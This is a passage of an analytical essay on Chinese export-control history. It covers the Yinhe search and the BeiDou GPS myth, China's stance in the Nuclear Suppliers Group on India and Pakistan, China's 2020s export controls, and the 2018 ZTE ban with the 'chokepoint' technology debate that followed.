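Today the Yinhe is probably best known for the story that the United States jammed or switched off its GPS, leaving it stranded, and that China responded by building its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. The GPS interference may not have happened, but Chen's *After 30 years, China's BeiDou is a GPS rival*, in the South China Morning Post, presents the jamming as fact.

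Reporting from the time does not support this. Los Angeles Times reports from that summer describe Chinese complaints about warships, aircraft and closed ports, but never mention GPS. The Chinese government had strong reason to mention it, since it was demanding $13 million and denouncing the United States on the front page of its main newspaper.

GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them and a ship's receiver sends nothing back, so the United States could not have used the satellites to cut off the Yinhe alone. It would have had to switch off the civilian signal over a large area, affecting many other vessels, or jam it from nearby. American warships were close enough to have jammed it, but jamming would not explain why the Yinhe stopped. Sailors had crossed oceans long before GPS, and the ship was waiting for a port that would accept it.

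A real policy called selective availability may have contributed to the story. In 1993 the United States was deliberately making the civilian GPS signal less accurate for users everywhere, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Errors of that size mattered more for designing missiles than for navigating a ship in open water.

The engineer Chen Fangyun proposed a two-satellite system in 1983, so the Yinhe cannot have given China the idea for BeiDou. Even the EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment, China's Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS*, an enthusiastic telling of the popular story, dates the idea to the 1980s. It calls the incident a catalyst, since work began in 1994 and the first satellite followed six years later. Chinese media reports likewise say that the Yinhe prompted Sun Jiadong and Shen Rongjun, two senior figures in the space programme, to write a letter proposing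 the project. The incident may well have helped them win approval, but the 1991 Gulf War had already shown how useful satellite navigation was to an army.

Writers often call the search of the Yinhe the "unforgettable humiliation" behind BeiDou, but others apply the phrase to a different event. *Alarm in China as GPS jammer discovered near space rocket launch site* (2022), published by the RNT Foundation, an American group that campaigns for more secure navigation signals, connects the phrase with the danger of relying on GPS for rockets. That version usually concerns missiles China fired near Taiwan in 1996, which is too late to explain why BeiDou began in 1994.

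The GPS story also changes the lesson of the incident. In 1993 China complained that it had been falsely accused, which better rules of evidence might have addressed. In the GPS version, the United States cuts China off from a technology, so the remedy is for China to build its own.

### Who has to prove what

China originally complained about the burden of proof. The United States accused it without publishing its evidence, and China had to prove its innocence by opening the ship's entire cargo in a foreign port. China also bore the cost of the delay. When the accusation turned out to be false, the United States did not apologise, pay compensation or explain the mistake.

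Some American remarks support this complaint. After the search, a senior official told the Los Angeles Times that he did not give "a good goddamn" whether the ship had carried the chemicals. What mattered to him was that people noticed the United States would act. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also defended acting on credible information, even though such information would sometimes be wrong.

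American law required more evidence to ban a trading company from the U.S. market than Washington needed to hold up the Yinhe for weeks. Einhorn told the U.S. Senate that an intelligence judgement might rest on a preponderance of the information, but that legal sanctions required a very high level of certainty. For chemical exports, officials also had to show that the seller knowingly contributed to a weapons programme.

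There were reasonable arguments for secrecy and haste, however. Publishing the intelligence might have exposed its sources, and once the ship unloaded there would have been nothing left to inspect.

Treaties can also make an accuser more careful. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators had finished in 1992, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another. The executive council can block the request by a three-quarters majority. If the council later decides that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. The CTBT has a similar provision for frivolous requests. Neither treaty entitles a wrongly accused state to an apology.

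The inspection also helped China greatly. Without it, the public would have had only an American claim and a Chinese denial, as it did with the M-11 missiles in Pakistan and the nuclear test that the United States alleged in 2026.

### Accusations that held up

The accusation against the Yinhe was false, but that is a poor reason to disbelieve other accusations. In December 1993, three months after the Yinhe was cleared, another case at a Saudi port involved a German ship carrying ammonium perchlorate, a chemical used in missile fuel. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* describes the seizure of the chemical, which had come from China through Hong Kong under a false label. Iraq, the suspected buyer, denied trying to import it. The seizure did not show that the Chinese government knew about the shipment.

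Other shipments did contain the kind of cargo that Washington had wrongly attributed to the Yinhe. In 1994 the United States imposed sanctions on an Austrian, a German and an Australian for supplying Chinese chemicals to Iran. It later penalised three front companies with offices in Hong Kong, where the authorities cooperated with the investigation and barred the companies from trading, according to the Wisconsin Project. American officials had identified some of the Chinese middlemen but not the manufacturer, and they lost track of the chemicals at Bandar Abbas.

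China came closest to admitting fault over the ring magnets that a Chinese organisation sold to Pakistan for uranium enrichment machines. According to Einhorn, China said it had removed the responsible official and punished him. Einhorn found it credible that senior leaders had not known about the sale, which was probably worth less than $70,000. He blamed many such exports on weak Chinese controls, but warned that if China kept failing to fix those controls, this would amount to a deliberate policy.

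According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the CIA reported in July 1997 that China had been the most significant supplier of goods and technology related to weapons of mass destruction in the second half of 1996. This assessment came from the accuser, and it is weaker evidence than a seized cargo or a punished official would be.

The United States lost some credibility over the Yinhe. Gates had worried that the failure would make everyone "super-cautious", and the Wisconsin Project later suggested that Washington might be reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence. Chinese exporters who really were supplying Iran would have benefited from that caution.

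## China as a supplier state and the dispute over India

Four main supplier regimes coordinate export controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. China belongs only to the NSG, which it joined in 2004. The NSG decides by consensus, so China can veto new rules or members, and it has used that power since 2016 to keep India out.

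### Why India's 1974 test led to a suppliers' club

The NPT requires safeguards on exports of nuclear equipment but does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting states, known as the Zangger Committee after its first chairman, began drawing up a list. They called it the Trigger List, because selling anything on it triggers three conditions. The buyer must promise not to use the item for an explosion, let the IAEA inspect it, and impose the same conditions if it resells it.

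On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* says the test demonstrated that nuclear technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused.

The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, responded by organising private talks in London among the main suppliers. He needed France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT and had stayed out of the Zangger Committee. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, Kissinger promised the French foreign minister that the group would act only by consensus, so that the others could not pressure France. China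 now benefits from the same consensus rule.

The suppliers adopted the Trigger List, added some technologies to it and agreed to apply their restrictions to all non-nuclear states, including NPT members. They stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about how much inspection to demand, and resumed only after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

In 1992 they added a second list for dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and special steels, which the Zangger Committee does not cover. They also began to require "full-scope safeguards". Until then, a supplier could sell a country a reactor if inspectors were allowed to visit that reactor. Under the new rule, a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to open all its nuclear sites to inspection, including any it had built itself. NPT members already had to do this, so the rule mainly affected India, Pakistan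 and Israel, which had stayed outside the treaty and had weapons plants they would not let anyone inspect.

### How China joined

In 1995, during talks on starting the stalled nuclear trade agreement, the United States asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee. According to the US State Department's *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, China chose the latter because it was supplying Pakistan with a power reactor at Chashma. Inspectors would have access to the reactor, which was enough for the Zangger Committee, but the NSG also required access to Pakistan's weapons plants, which they would not have.

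China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997. It also issued nuclear export regulations based on the NSG's list and banned help to foreign nuclear plants that inspectors could not visit. It had therefore adopted much of the NSG's system before it applied to join in January 2004.

On 4 May, while its application to join the NSG was pending, China agreed to supply a second reactor at Chashma. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group* reports that members of the US Congress were unhappy about this at a hearing two weeks later. Henry Hyde, who chaired the House committee, called China one of the world's "principal sinners" on proliferation. The US House of Representatives transcript also records a warning that China might hinder the NSG's work from inside. John Wolf, the State Department official responsible, said he would have preferred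 China not to supply the reactor. But he thought other members could put more pressure on China if it belonged to the group and followed the "same rules as every other nuclear supplier".

The NSG admitted China at its meeting in Gothenburg at the end of May, together with Estonia, Lithuania and Malta. A Chinese vice minister, Zhang Huazhu, said that China's entry "contributes tremendously" to non-proliferation, according to China Daily's *China joins Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004). A few months later, the MTCR's members failed to agree on China's application. Many governments belonged to both groups, and they evidently had more confidence in China's nuclear controls than in its missile controls.

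### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a plan for nuclear trade between their countries. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It eventually offered to open 14 of its 22 reactors. This fell well short of full-scope safeguards, the NSG's main requirement, so the United States asked the group to exempt India.

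Supporters argued that the deal would bring more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not spread weapons technology. Critics replied that India was short of uranium, and that importing fuel for power stations would let it use more of its own uranium for bombs. They also objected to rewarding a country for staying outside the NPT, since states such as Japan and Brazil had renounced nuclear weapons to get the same trade.

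Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the opposition in the NSG. China let them do most of the arguing, though a People's Daily article a few days before the final meeting called the deal a major blow to non-proliferation. On 5 September 2008 India's foreign minister repeated India's promise not to test nuclear weapons again, which helped persuade the remaining doubters. The NSG approved the exemption the next day.

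China could have blocked the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India on its own but did not. By then, a veto would have made China solely responsible, in the eyes of Washington and Delhi, for wrecking a project that the American president cared about. China asked the group to give equal treatment to other countries that wanted nuclear energy, which many observers took as a reference to Pakistan.

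### Reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan never received an exemption like India's, but China kept selling it reactors. A few months before China joined the NSG, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling uranium enrichment technology abroad, and few governments wanted to relax the rules for his country.

| Reactor | Agreed | Started operating | Position under NSG rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma-1 | 1991 | 2000 | Agreed before China joined |
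| Chashma-2 | May 2004 | 2011 | Agreed three weeks before China joined |
| Chashma-3 and -4 | 2009–10 | 2016 and 2017 | Disputed |
| Karachi-2 and -3 | 2013 | 2021 and 2022 | Disputed |
| Chashma-5 | 2023 | Under construction | Disputed |

The NSG exempts deals a member made before joining, so the second Chashma reactor was clearly allowed. China argued that the exemption also covered the third and fourth reactors, because they followed from an older nuclear cooperation agreement with Pakistan. American officials replied that China had not mentioned these two reactors when it joined. China did not publish the agreement, so outsiders could not check what it covered.

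World Politics Review's *Understanding U.S. Policy on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal* called the sale a direct contravention of China's commitments. It is hard to disagree, because if a general promise of cooperation from before 2004 covers any reactor China later builds, the NSG's main rule will never apply to Chinese sales to Pakistan.

In the years before the exemption, Russia had already interpreted the rule loosely to sell India nuclear fuel, arguing that an Indian power station needed it for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, describes first Russia and then China as testing the NSG's credibility with such exports. The group did not punish either country and has no power to do so.

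The best argument for China's reactor sales to Pakistan is that they give Pakistan roughly what India has been allowed to buy since 2008. The IAEA inspects the Chashma and Karachi reactors, and they are not part of Pakistan's weapons programme. But the United States had asked the NSG for an exemption for India, while China did not ask for one for Pakistan and probably would not have got it.

### India's application

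The 2008 exemption let India buy nuclear goods but gave it no say in the NSG's rules. The United States began supporting Indian membership in 2010. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan followed a week later. At the NSG's meeting in Seoul that June, the members could not agree whether to admit a state outside the NPT. Several had doubts, but China was the most determined opponent.

China says that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should belong to the NPT, which India could join only by giving up its nuclear weapons. If the group wants to admit states outside the treaty, China says it must agree on criteria that apply equally to all of them before considering individual countries.

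India pointed out that France had helped to found the NSG 18 years before it joined the NPT. China answered that France, as a founder, had never had to apply for membership. That distinction is legally weak. A better one is that France had tested a bomb in 1960 and so already met the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Brazil is also an awkward case for China, because it joined the NSG in 1996, two years before it joined the NPT. But by 1996 Brazil had renounced nuclear weapons in a regional treaty and opened all its nuclear sites to inspection, which India refuses to do.

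Late in 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the NSG, drafted a list of nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. India had already made most of them in 2008. Pakistan complained that the list was written to fit India, and the members did not adopt it.

India remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in June 2016, days after the group's Seoul meeting, and then the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. China is not a member of these three regimes, so it had no vote on India's admission. India can now veto China's admission to the MTCR and Wassenaar.

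### Principle, Pakistan or a closed club

China's argument from principle is reasonable in itself. If a state can build nuclear weapons outside the NPT and still help run the nuclear trade, other states have less reason to stay in the treaty. China has also been consistent in its language. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, still says that strengthening the NPT should be the "goal of and criterion for the Group's work".

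China's conduct was less consistent. If China had cared mainly about the NPT, it would have objected more strongly to the exemption in 2008 and stopped selling reactors to Pakistan after Chashma-2.

Loyalty to Pakistan explains China's call for equal criteria better than its insistence on NPT membership. Requiring NPT membership would exclude Pakistan as well as India, but equal criteria might let both in. Pakistan also has good reason to fear India joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group first, because India could then veto Pakistan's application and any exemption for it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that each applicant has a powerful friend in the group, as the United States and its allies draw closer to India and China's alliance with Pakistan grows firmer.

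China also has its own reasons to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Admitting India would weaken the special status that the NPT gives China, and India is a rival that China fought in a border war in 1962. China loses very little by keeping India out, because the exemption already lets India trade. Exclusion does deny India status and a vote, which leaves existing members in control of the rules. China complained about the same kind of control when the MTCR's founders wrote their guidelines without it.

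All three motives probably matter. Pakistan and the rivalry with India explain why China has held out for a decade, and the NPT gives it an argument that countries such as Austria and New Zealand can respect. Circumstances had also changed since 2008. China was much stronger by 2016, and a veto that year blocked only India's membership, which mattered less to Washington than the nuclear deal.

### China's own export controls

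China's first export controls in the 1990s covered weapons and the goods used to make them, largely in response to American pressure. The much broader Export Control Law of October 2020 lets the government control any goods, technology or services on grounds of "national security and interests", impose temporary controls on items not yet listed, and blacklist foreign buyers who break its conditions. Article 48 allows China to retaliate against a country that abuses export controls to harm it. In December 2024 China merged its separate dual-use lists into one.

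The law's first major test came with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use them in magnets for electric motors, missiles and wind turbines, and China refines around 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop production lines.

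That October China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The United States had long applied its own controls to foreign goods containing American technology, over the objections of Chinese officials. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licensing requirements.

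China has since aimed its controls at particular companies. On 22 June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American firms, including makers of military drones and some companies involved in rare earth mining. According to AsiaOne's *China hits back at US sanctions on tech giants* (2026), the ban was a response to an American decision to bar leading Chinese technology companies from defence contracts. Earlier that month, The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reported that Chinese scientists had listed technologies in 63 sectors that China might withhold from foreigners. The list is a proposal by researchers, and the government may not adopt it.

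An official list followed on 16 October, when two ministries published a draft adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern artificial intelligence, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft exempts anything already public through open-source release or academic papers.

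Chinese explanations of the draft resemble those Western governments have given for their own controls. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the draft did not target any specific country, and the Wassenaar Arrangement includes a similar statement about itself. An executive at a Chinese solar company praised the policy of "fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones". The American "N-2" practice towards Chinese chip factories was similar. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, said the catalogue also protects China's economic interests and stops foreigners from cherry-picking its best technology.

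For about twenty years China has helped decide what other countries may buy, and it now withholds technology for security, retaliation and commercial advantage. Chinese accounts that present the country only as a victim of technology denial omit this. China's older complaints are not false, however. It had no part in writing CoCom's lists, and much of its retaliation in 2025 and 2026 responded to earlier American measures. The solar controls are harder to describe as self-defence, because China leads the solar industry and nobody was withholding the technology from it.

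### The campaign at the United Nations

While building up its own export controls, China also campaigned against other countries' controls. In 2021 it sponsored a UN resolution called "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021) gives the text and lists 27 sponsors, including Russia and Pakistan but not India. The resolution declares that all states have an "inalienable right" to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and requests that the UN secretary-general collect governments' views on what those restrictions are.

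The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the resolution on 3 November 2021 by 75 votes to 55. Kristin Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that the United States was among the opponents. The other 63 UN members abstained or did not vote, so fewer than half of all members voted with China. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December and passed new versions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The Chinese government says the 2022 and 2024 versions passed by "an overwhelming majority".

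The resolution does not define "undue", and most of the dispute depends on that word. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024) accepts that states have a sovereign right to control dual-use goods and that some controls are necessary. It accuses "a certain country", clearly the United States, of wanting to rebuild CoCom.

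The paper also responds to two American statistics. To the claim that export controls affect less than one percent of world trade, China replies that this one percent contains the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up. To the claim that the United States rejects only a small share of licence applications, China replies that most of the rejected ones come from developing countries. The first reply is a good one, because restricted trade can be important even when its value is small. But it applies equally to Chinese rare earths, which are a tiny part of world trade and whose restriction still stopped car factories.

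The white paper of November 2025 made the same case at greater length. It was China's first on arms control in twenty years, as Rust (2025) notes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. In it, China accuses "a handful of countries" of using non-proliferation as an excuse to cut supply chains and hold back developing countries, and presents its own controls as law-based and standardised. The chapter on export controls does not mention rare earths, although China had suspended its October measures a few weeks earlier.

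The resolution also says that control arrangements should be "open to participation by all States". China can reconcile this with its treatment of India by pointing to the NPT, which it regards as a condition of admission. But a country that has been refused admission to a supplier regime, as India has, could cite the sentence to support its case.

On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the General Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that attempts to build an "iron curtain" in science and technology had no popular support. Seven weeks earlier, his government had proposed restricting exports of technology for making polysilicon, wafers and solar cells. The original resolution says that non-proliferation controls should not restrict technology that developing countries need for sustainable development.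 The proposed solar rules would hinder a developing country that wanted to make its own panels, even if, as China could answer, they have nothing to do with non-proliferation and China still sells cheap panels to everyone.

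## The 2018 ZTE order and "chokepoint" technologies

On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American goods for seven years. By 9 May the company's main operations had stopped. ZTE had broken American law for years and lied about it, which made it hard to present as a victim. But its near-collapse alarmed even people in China who had no sympathy for its managers, and started a public discussion of which other foreign technologies Chinese industry could not do without.

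### Sales to Iran and the guilty plea of 2017

In December 2010 ZTE signed two contracts to build telephone networks in Iran, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The networks needed American components, which ZTE could not legally send there without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, the company shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without a licence between 2010 and 2016.

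ZTE packed the American parts in containers with its own equipment and left them off the customs forms. In 2011 four senior managers signed a memo proposing "isolation companies", which would supply the American parts and hide ZTE's role. ZTE paused the sales after Reuters reported on them in March 2012, but resumed them while the US government was investigating. It assigned about 13 employees to remove the new sales from its databases. It also deceived its outside lawyers, who assured American officials that the trade had ended.

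The Commerce Department first cut off ZTE's American supplies in March 2016, which led the company to negotiate (Benton Institute, *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*). A year later, ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement. It also admitted 380 violations of export rules, 96 of them for obstructing the investigation.

### Thirty-nine employees and their bonuses

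The 2017 settlement included a seven-year ban on American supplies, which the government suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms. One term required ZTE to answer official questions truthfully.

In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the US government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in the Iranian sales. In February 2018 officials asked for an update on each employee. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised reprimands, and that all but one of the employees in question had received their 2016 bonuses. Some of them had signed the plan for evading the law or helped to destroy the evidence.

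ZTE wanted time to finish an internal investigation, and asked why it would knowingly risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, replied in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the affair. It also reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, losing another $300 million probably would not either. The bureau therefore activated the whole ban, which was to run until March 2025.

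### How a denial order works

A denial order restricts a particular buyer, whereas a control list restricts goods by their specifications and leaves ordinary buyers able to apply for a licence. The 2018 order barred ZTE from applying for or using an export licence, and from buying, receiving, using, selling, financing or servicing anything covered by American export rules.

The order also applied to everyone who dealt with ZTE. Nobody could export such goods to the company, re-export them from a third country, or help it get them. Nobody could repair or modify American goods that ZTE already owned. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the ban covered even common electronic components and commercial software that normally need no licence for China.

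The legal news site JD Supra put the American share of components in ZTE's products at 25 to 30 percent. ZTE could still buy the rest from other suppliers, but it could not sell a phone without its main processor. The news agency AFP reported that ZTE's phones ran on American chips and Google's Android operating system, and that its fibre-optic networks also depended on American parts (Zhang and Mcmorrow, 2018).

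On 9 May ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its major operating activities "have ceased". DW reported that the company had enough cash to meet its obligations and was asking Washington to change or reverse the order.

### The settlement

On 7 June the Commerce Department announced a new agreement. ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow at an American bank, and the department lifted the ban on 13 July.

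| | 2017 settlement | 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | $892 million | $1 billion |
| Suspended | $300 million | $400 million, held in escrow |
| Total | $1.19 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Supervision | An independent monitor for three years | A compliance team chosen by the US government for ten years |
| Management | – | ZTE replaces its whole board and senior leadership |

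The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) put the penalty at $1.761 billion, which equals the $1.4 billion plus the $361 million ZTE had already paid the department in 2017. If ZTE breaks the terms during the ten years, it can lose the $400 million and face a new ten-year ban (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2018).

### Law enforcement or a show of power

The American legal case was strong. ZTE had admitted the violations, accepted the suspended ban in writing and then made false statements, which it also admitted. China could not complain that the accusation was false, as it could after the search of the Yinhe.

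Chinese critics were more concerned with what the punishment revealed about American intentions and power. Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in 2018 that the American government was using Cold War methods to contain the rise of Chinese high technology. Whatever the motive, an acting assistant secretary had signed an order that halted one of China's best-known technology companies in less than a month, without a court hearing. A more honest company would have been safer only if Washington reserved this power for companies that broke the law.

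Chinese officials raised the ban on ZTE during trade talks in Beijing in early May 2018. Soon afterwards, President Trump announced that he had told the Commerce Department to help get ZTE "back into business" (quoted in JD Supra's *Commerce Strikes Deal With Chinese Telecom Company ZTE With Largest Fine*). The next day he linked the matter to the larger trade deal he was negotiating and to his personal relationship with President Xi Jinping. If the ban was negotiable in trade talks, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington might impose one to gain leverage in such talks.

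Many American politicians disliked this too. In June the Senate voted to restore the ban as part of a defence bill, but the final version did not include it. The terms were still harsh for ZTE, which had to pay more than in 2017 and let a foreign government choose the people who would monitor it.

### A newspaper's list of 35 technologies

The Diplomat's *Liu Yadong, Mr. Science, and China's Shaky Modernity* (2018) called the ban a watershed in Chinese discussion of science and technology. Until then the mood had been confident. Cinemas were showing *Amazing China*, a documentary about the country's achievements under Xi, and the state news agency had celebrated high-speed rail, electronic payments, shared bicycles and online shopping as China's "four new great inventions".

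On 19 April, four days after the order, Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, began a series on technologies that China could not make well enough on its own. It had published 35 articles by 3 July, each about one technology. The usual Chinese term for them is *kabozi*, "stuck by the neck", which English translators translate as "chokepoint" or "stranglehold".

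CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of the series. The one-page version, *Summary of Chokepoints*, uses "chokepoint" to mean a critical imported technology whose loss would disrupt a vital Chinese industry. The list includes chips, the lithography machines that print them, operating systems and databases, as well as lesser-known products such as steel for aircraft landing gear, bearings for tunnelling machines and cutters for maintaining railway tracks. It also includes airworthiness standards. China had written its own rules for certifying aircraft engines, but other countries did not recognise its certificates.

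American companies did not control most of these technologies alone. In *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, an appendix to the CSET study, the leading suppliers are all American for only four items: operating systems, databases, radio components for phones, and certain supplies for genetic research. Japanese suppliers appear in 18 entries, and ten entries list foreign suppliers but no American ones. The United States would therefore have needed help from its allies, especially Japan, to cut China off from many of the technologies on the list.

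The articles gave more space to Chinese weaknesses than to foreign hostility. A Chinese oil company told one engineer that it "wouldn't dare to use" domestic underwater connectors, because a failure would cost too much. Banks would not consider Chinese databases. Some factories preferred second-hand foreign robots to new Chinese ones. Chinese manufacturers therefore had few customers who could tell them what was wrong with their products.

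Much of the missing knowledge was practical experience. The head of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, recalled an engineer at its Dutch competitor ASML saying the Chinese could not copy the machines even with the blueprints. According to CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), a translation of a summary on the Education Ministry's website, China knew which metals went into the railway cutters but not the proportions. The article compared the proportions to an ancestral recipe for Chinese medicine.

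One expert, Xia Gang, worried most about a short foreign ban on chip-design software, because Chinese users would pirate the foreign programs and wait for the ban to end. He argued that a ban lasting decades would force China to "stand on its own feet". The chip designer Hu Weiwu was more hopeful and said China could have coped with the ZTE ban if it had come in 2023.

### Liu Yadong on Chinese boasting

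Liu Yadong, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, explained the purpose of the series at a seminar in Beijing on 21 June. He said the large gap between China and developed Western countries should be common knowledge, but it had become a problem because people who exaggerated China's achievements "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves", according to the South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader*.

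Liu blamed the gap on weak theoretical knowledge, a shortage of skills, and too little patience to see projects through. The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* (2018) reported that he also thought the boasting was dangerous because it encouraged foreigners to see China as a threat. In another talk, he blamed a lack of scientific spirit for many of the country's problems, including weak basic research and widespread fraud (the South China Morning Post's *A century on, China still lacks the drive for scientific truth*).

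The nationalist Global Times praised Liu for encouraging self-criticism, though it added that China should stay optimistic and not let other countries contain it. Later uses of "chokepoint" have often put more emphasis on foreign restrictions than on China's own weaknesses. The computer scientist Lu (2023) opened an essay with American sanctions and embargoes, but still named weak basic research and manufacturers that avoided domestic parts whenever they could among the underlying causes.

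Chinese scholars have not agreed on exactly what counts as a chokepoint. A Chinese review of this research found that scholars paid most attention to the technological gap and too little to international relations. This omission is serious because a large gap is dangerous only if suppliers might refuse to sell.

### From Xi's speeches to research funding

Xi was warning about reliance on foreign technology years before the ZTE order. In February 2015 he told scientists in Xi'an that China could not get core technology by begging for it, according to the news site Huanqiu. In a 2016 national innovation strategy, China complained that others controlled certain "key and core technologies".

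The ban made the call for self-reliance more urgent. New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) describes how Xi toured high-tech facilities in late April 2018, called for self-reliance and praised China's achievements during the Cold War. The embargo and the Soviet withdrawal had long served as arguments for self-reliance, and Xi could now add a current example. A month later he told the country's leading scientists and engineers that self-reliance was the basis on which the Chinese nation stood in the world, Xinhua reported. The party's theory journal published that speech in 2021, as the government released its new five-year plan, and it is available in English as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*.

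According to The Asymmetric, a newsletter on technology and security, China's main government science funder launched an emergency project on chokepoint technologies, and Beijing set up a national system to protect its high-tech companies. In September 2020 Bai Chunli, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China would turn the American "chokepoint" list into a list of research tasks. An article reposted by the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2020) compared the urgency of this work only to that of the Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

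Provinces copied the method. In January 2022 Shaanxi published its second list of chokepoint projects, with 100 tasks that companies and institutes could bid for. The first ten concerned computer-controlled machine tools, including advanced five-axis machines, a type long on Western governments' control lists.

In 2018 Li Guojie had recommended a slightly different policy, in which the government and state companies would provide a protected market for Chinese chips and software. He thought China could not replace all its imported chips, which cost more than $260 billion a year, and did not need to. In his view, Chinese chip and software companies needed customers willing to try their products more than they needed research grants. His proposal fit the newspaper's evidence about cautious buyers better than a long list of research projects did.

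China's concern about chokepoint technologies has lasted. Han Yanni, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, wrote in 2025 that others still controlled many core technologies and that states increasingly used technology as a sanctions weapon. In October 2025, the party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" in fields including chips, machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software. The Star reported that by June 2026 Chinese researchers were also discussing how to protect China's own technology, since some Chinese companies were approaching the global frontier.

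### The list seven years later

*China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (Zhang, 2025), a newsletter's translation of a Chinese article, is the most detailed public review of the 35 items. The table compares some of its findings with the newspaper's 2018 descriptions. Chip generations are in nanometres, and smaller numbers are more advanced.

| Technology | 2018 | 2025 |
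|---|---|---|
| Lidar (laser sensors for self-driving cars) | One American company had over 80 percent of the market | Hesai and RoboSense, both Chinese, compete worldwide |
| Landing-gear steel | The first C919 airliner prototype used imported material | The C919 uses Chinese steel |
| Large gas turbines | Foreign makers withheld the core technology | China can design and build its own |
| Phone operating systems | American systems had almost the whole market | Huawei's HarmonyOS has just over 4 percent |
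| Chips | Mass production at 28 nanometres | Mass production at 14 and trial production at 7 |
| Lithography machines | The best Chinese machine worked at 90 nanometres | SMEE has delivered a 28-nanometre machine; only ASML sells the most advanced type |
| Transmission electron microscopes | No Chinese company made them | China imports over 90 percent of its high-end scientific instruments |

The newsletter's headline claim is that China has broken foreign monopolies in 60 to 70 percent of the areas, but its conclusion gives the same range for the weaker claim of "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress". It claims domestic substitution in more than 21 areas but names only about ten, mostly without market shares. It assesses aircraft engines as a whole, although the original list covered only their housings and certification. The successes in the table are plausible, but the overall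 percentage is not a reliable measure of independence.

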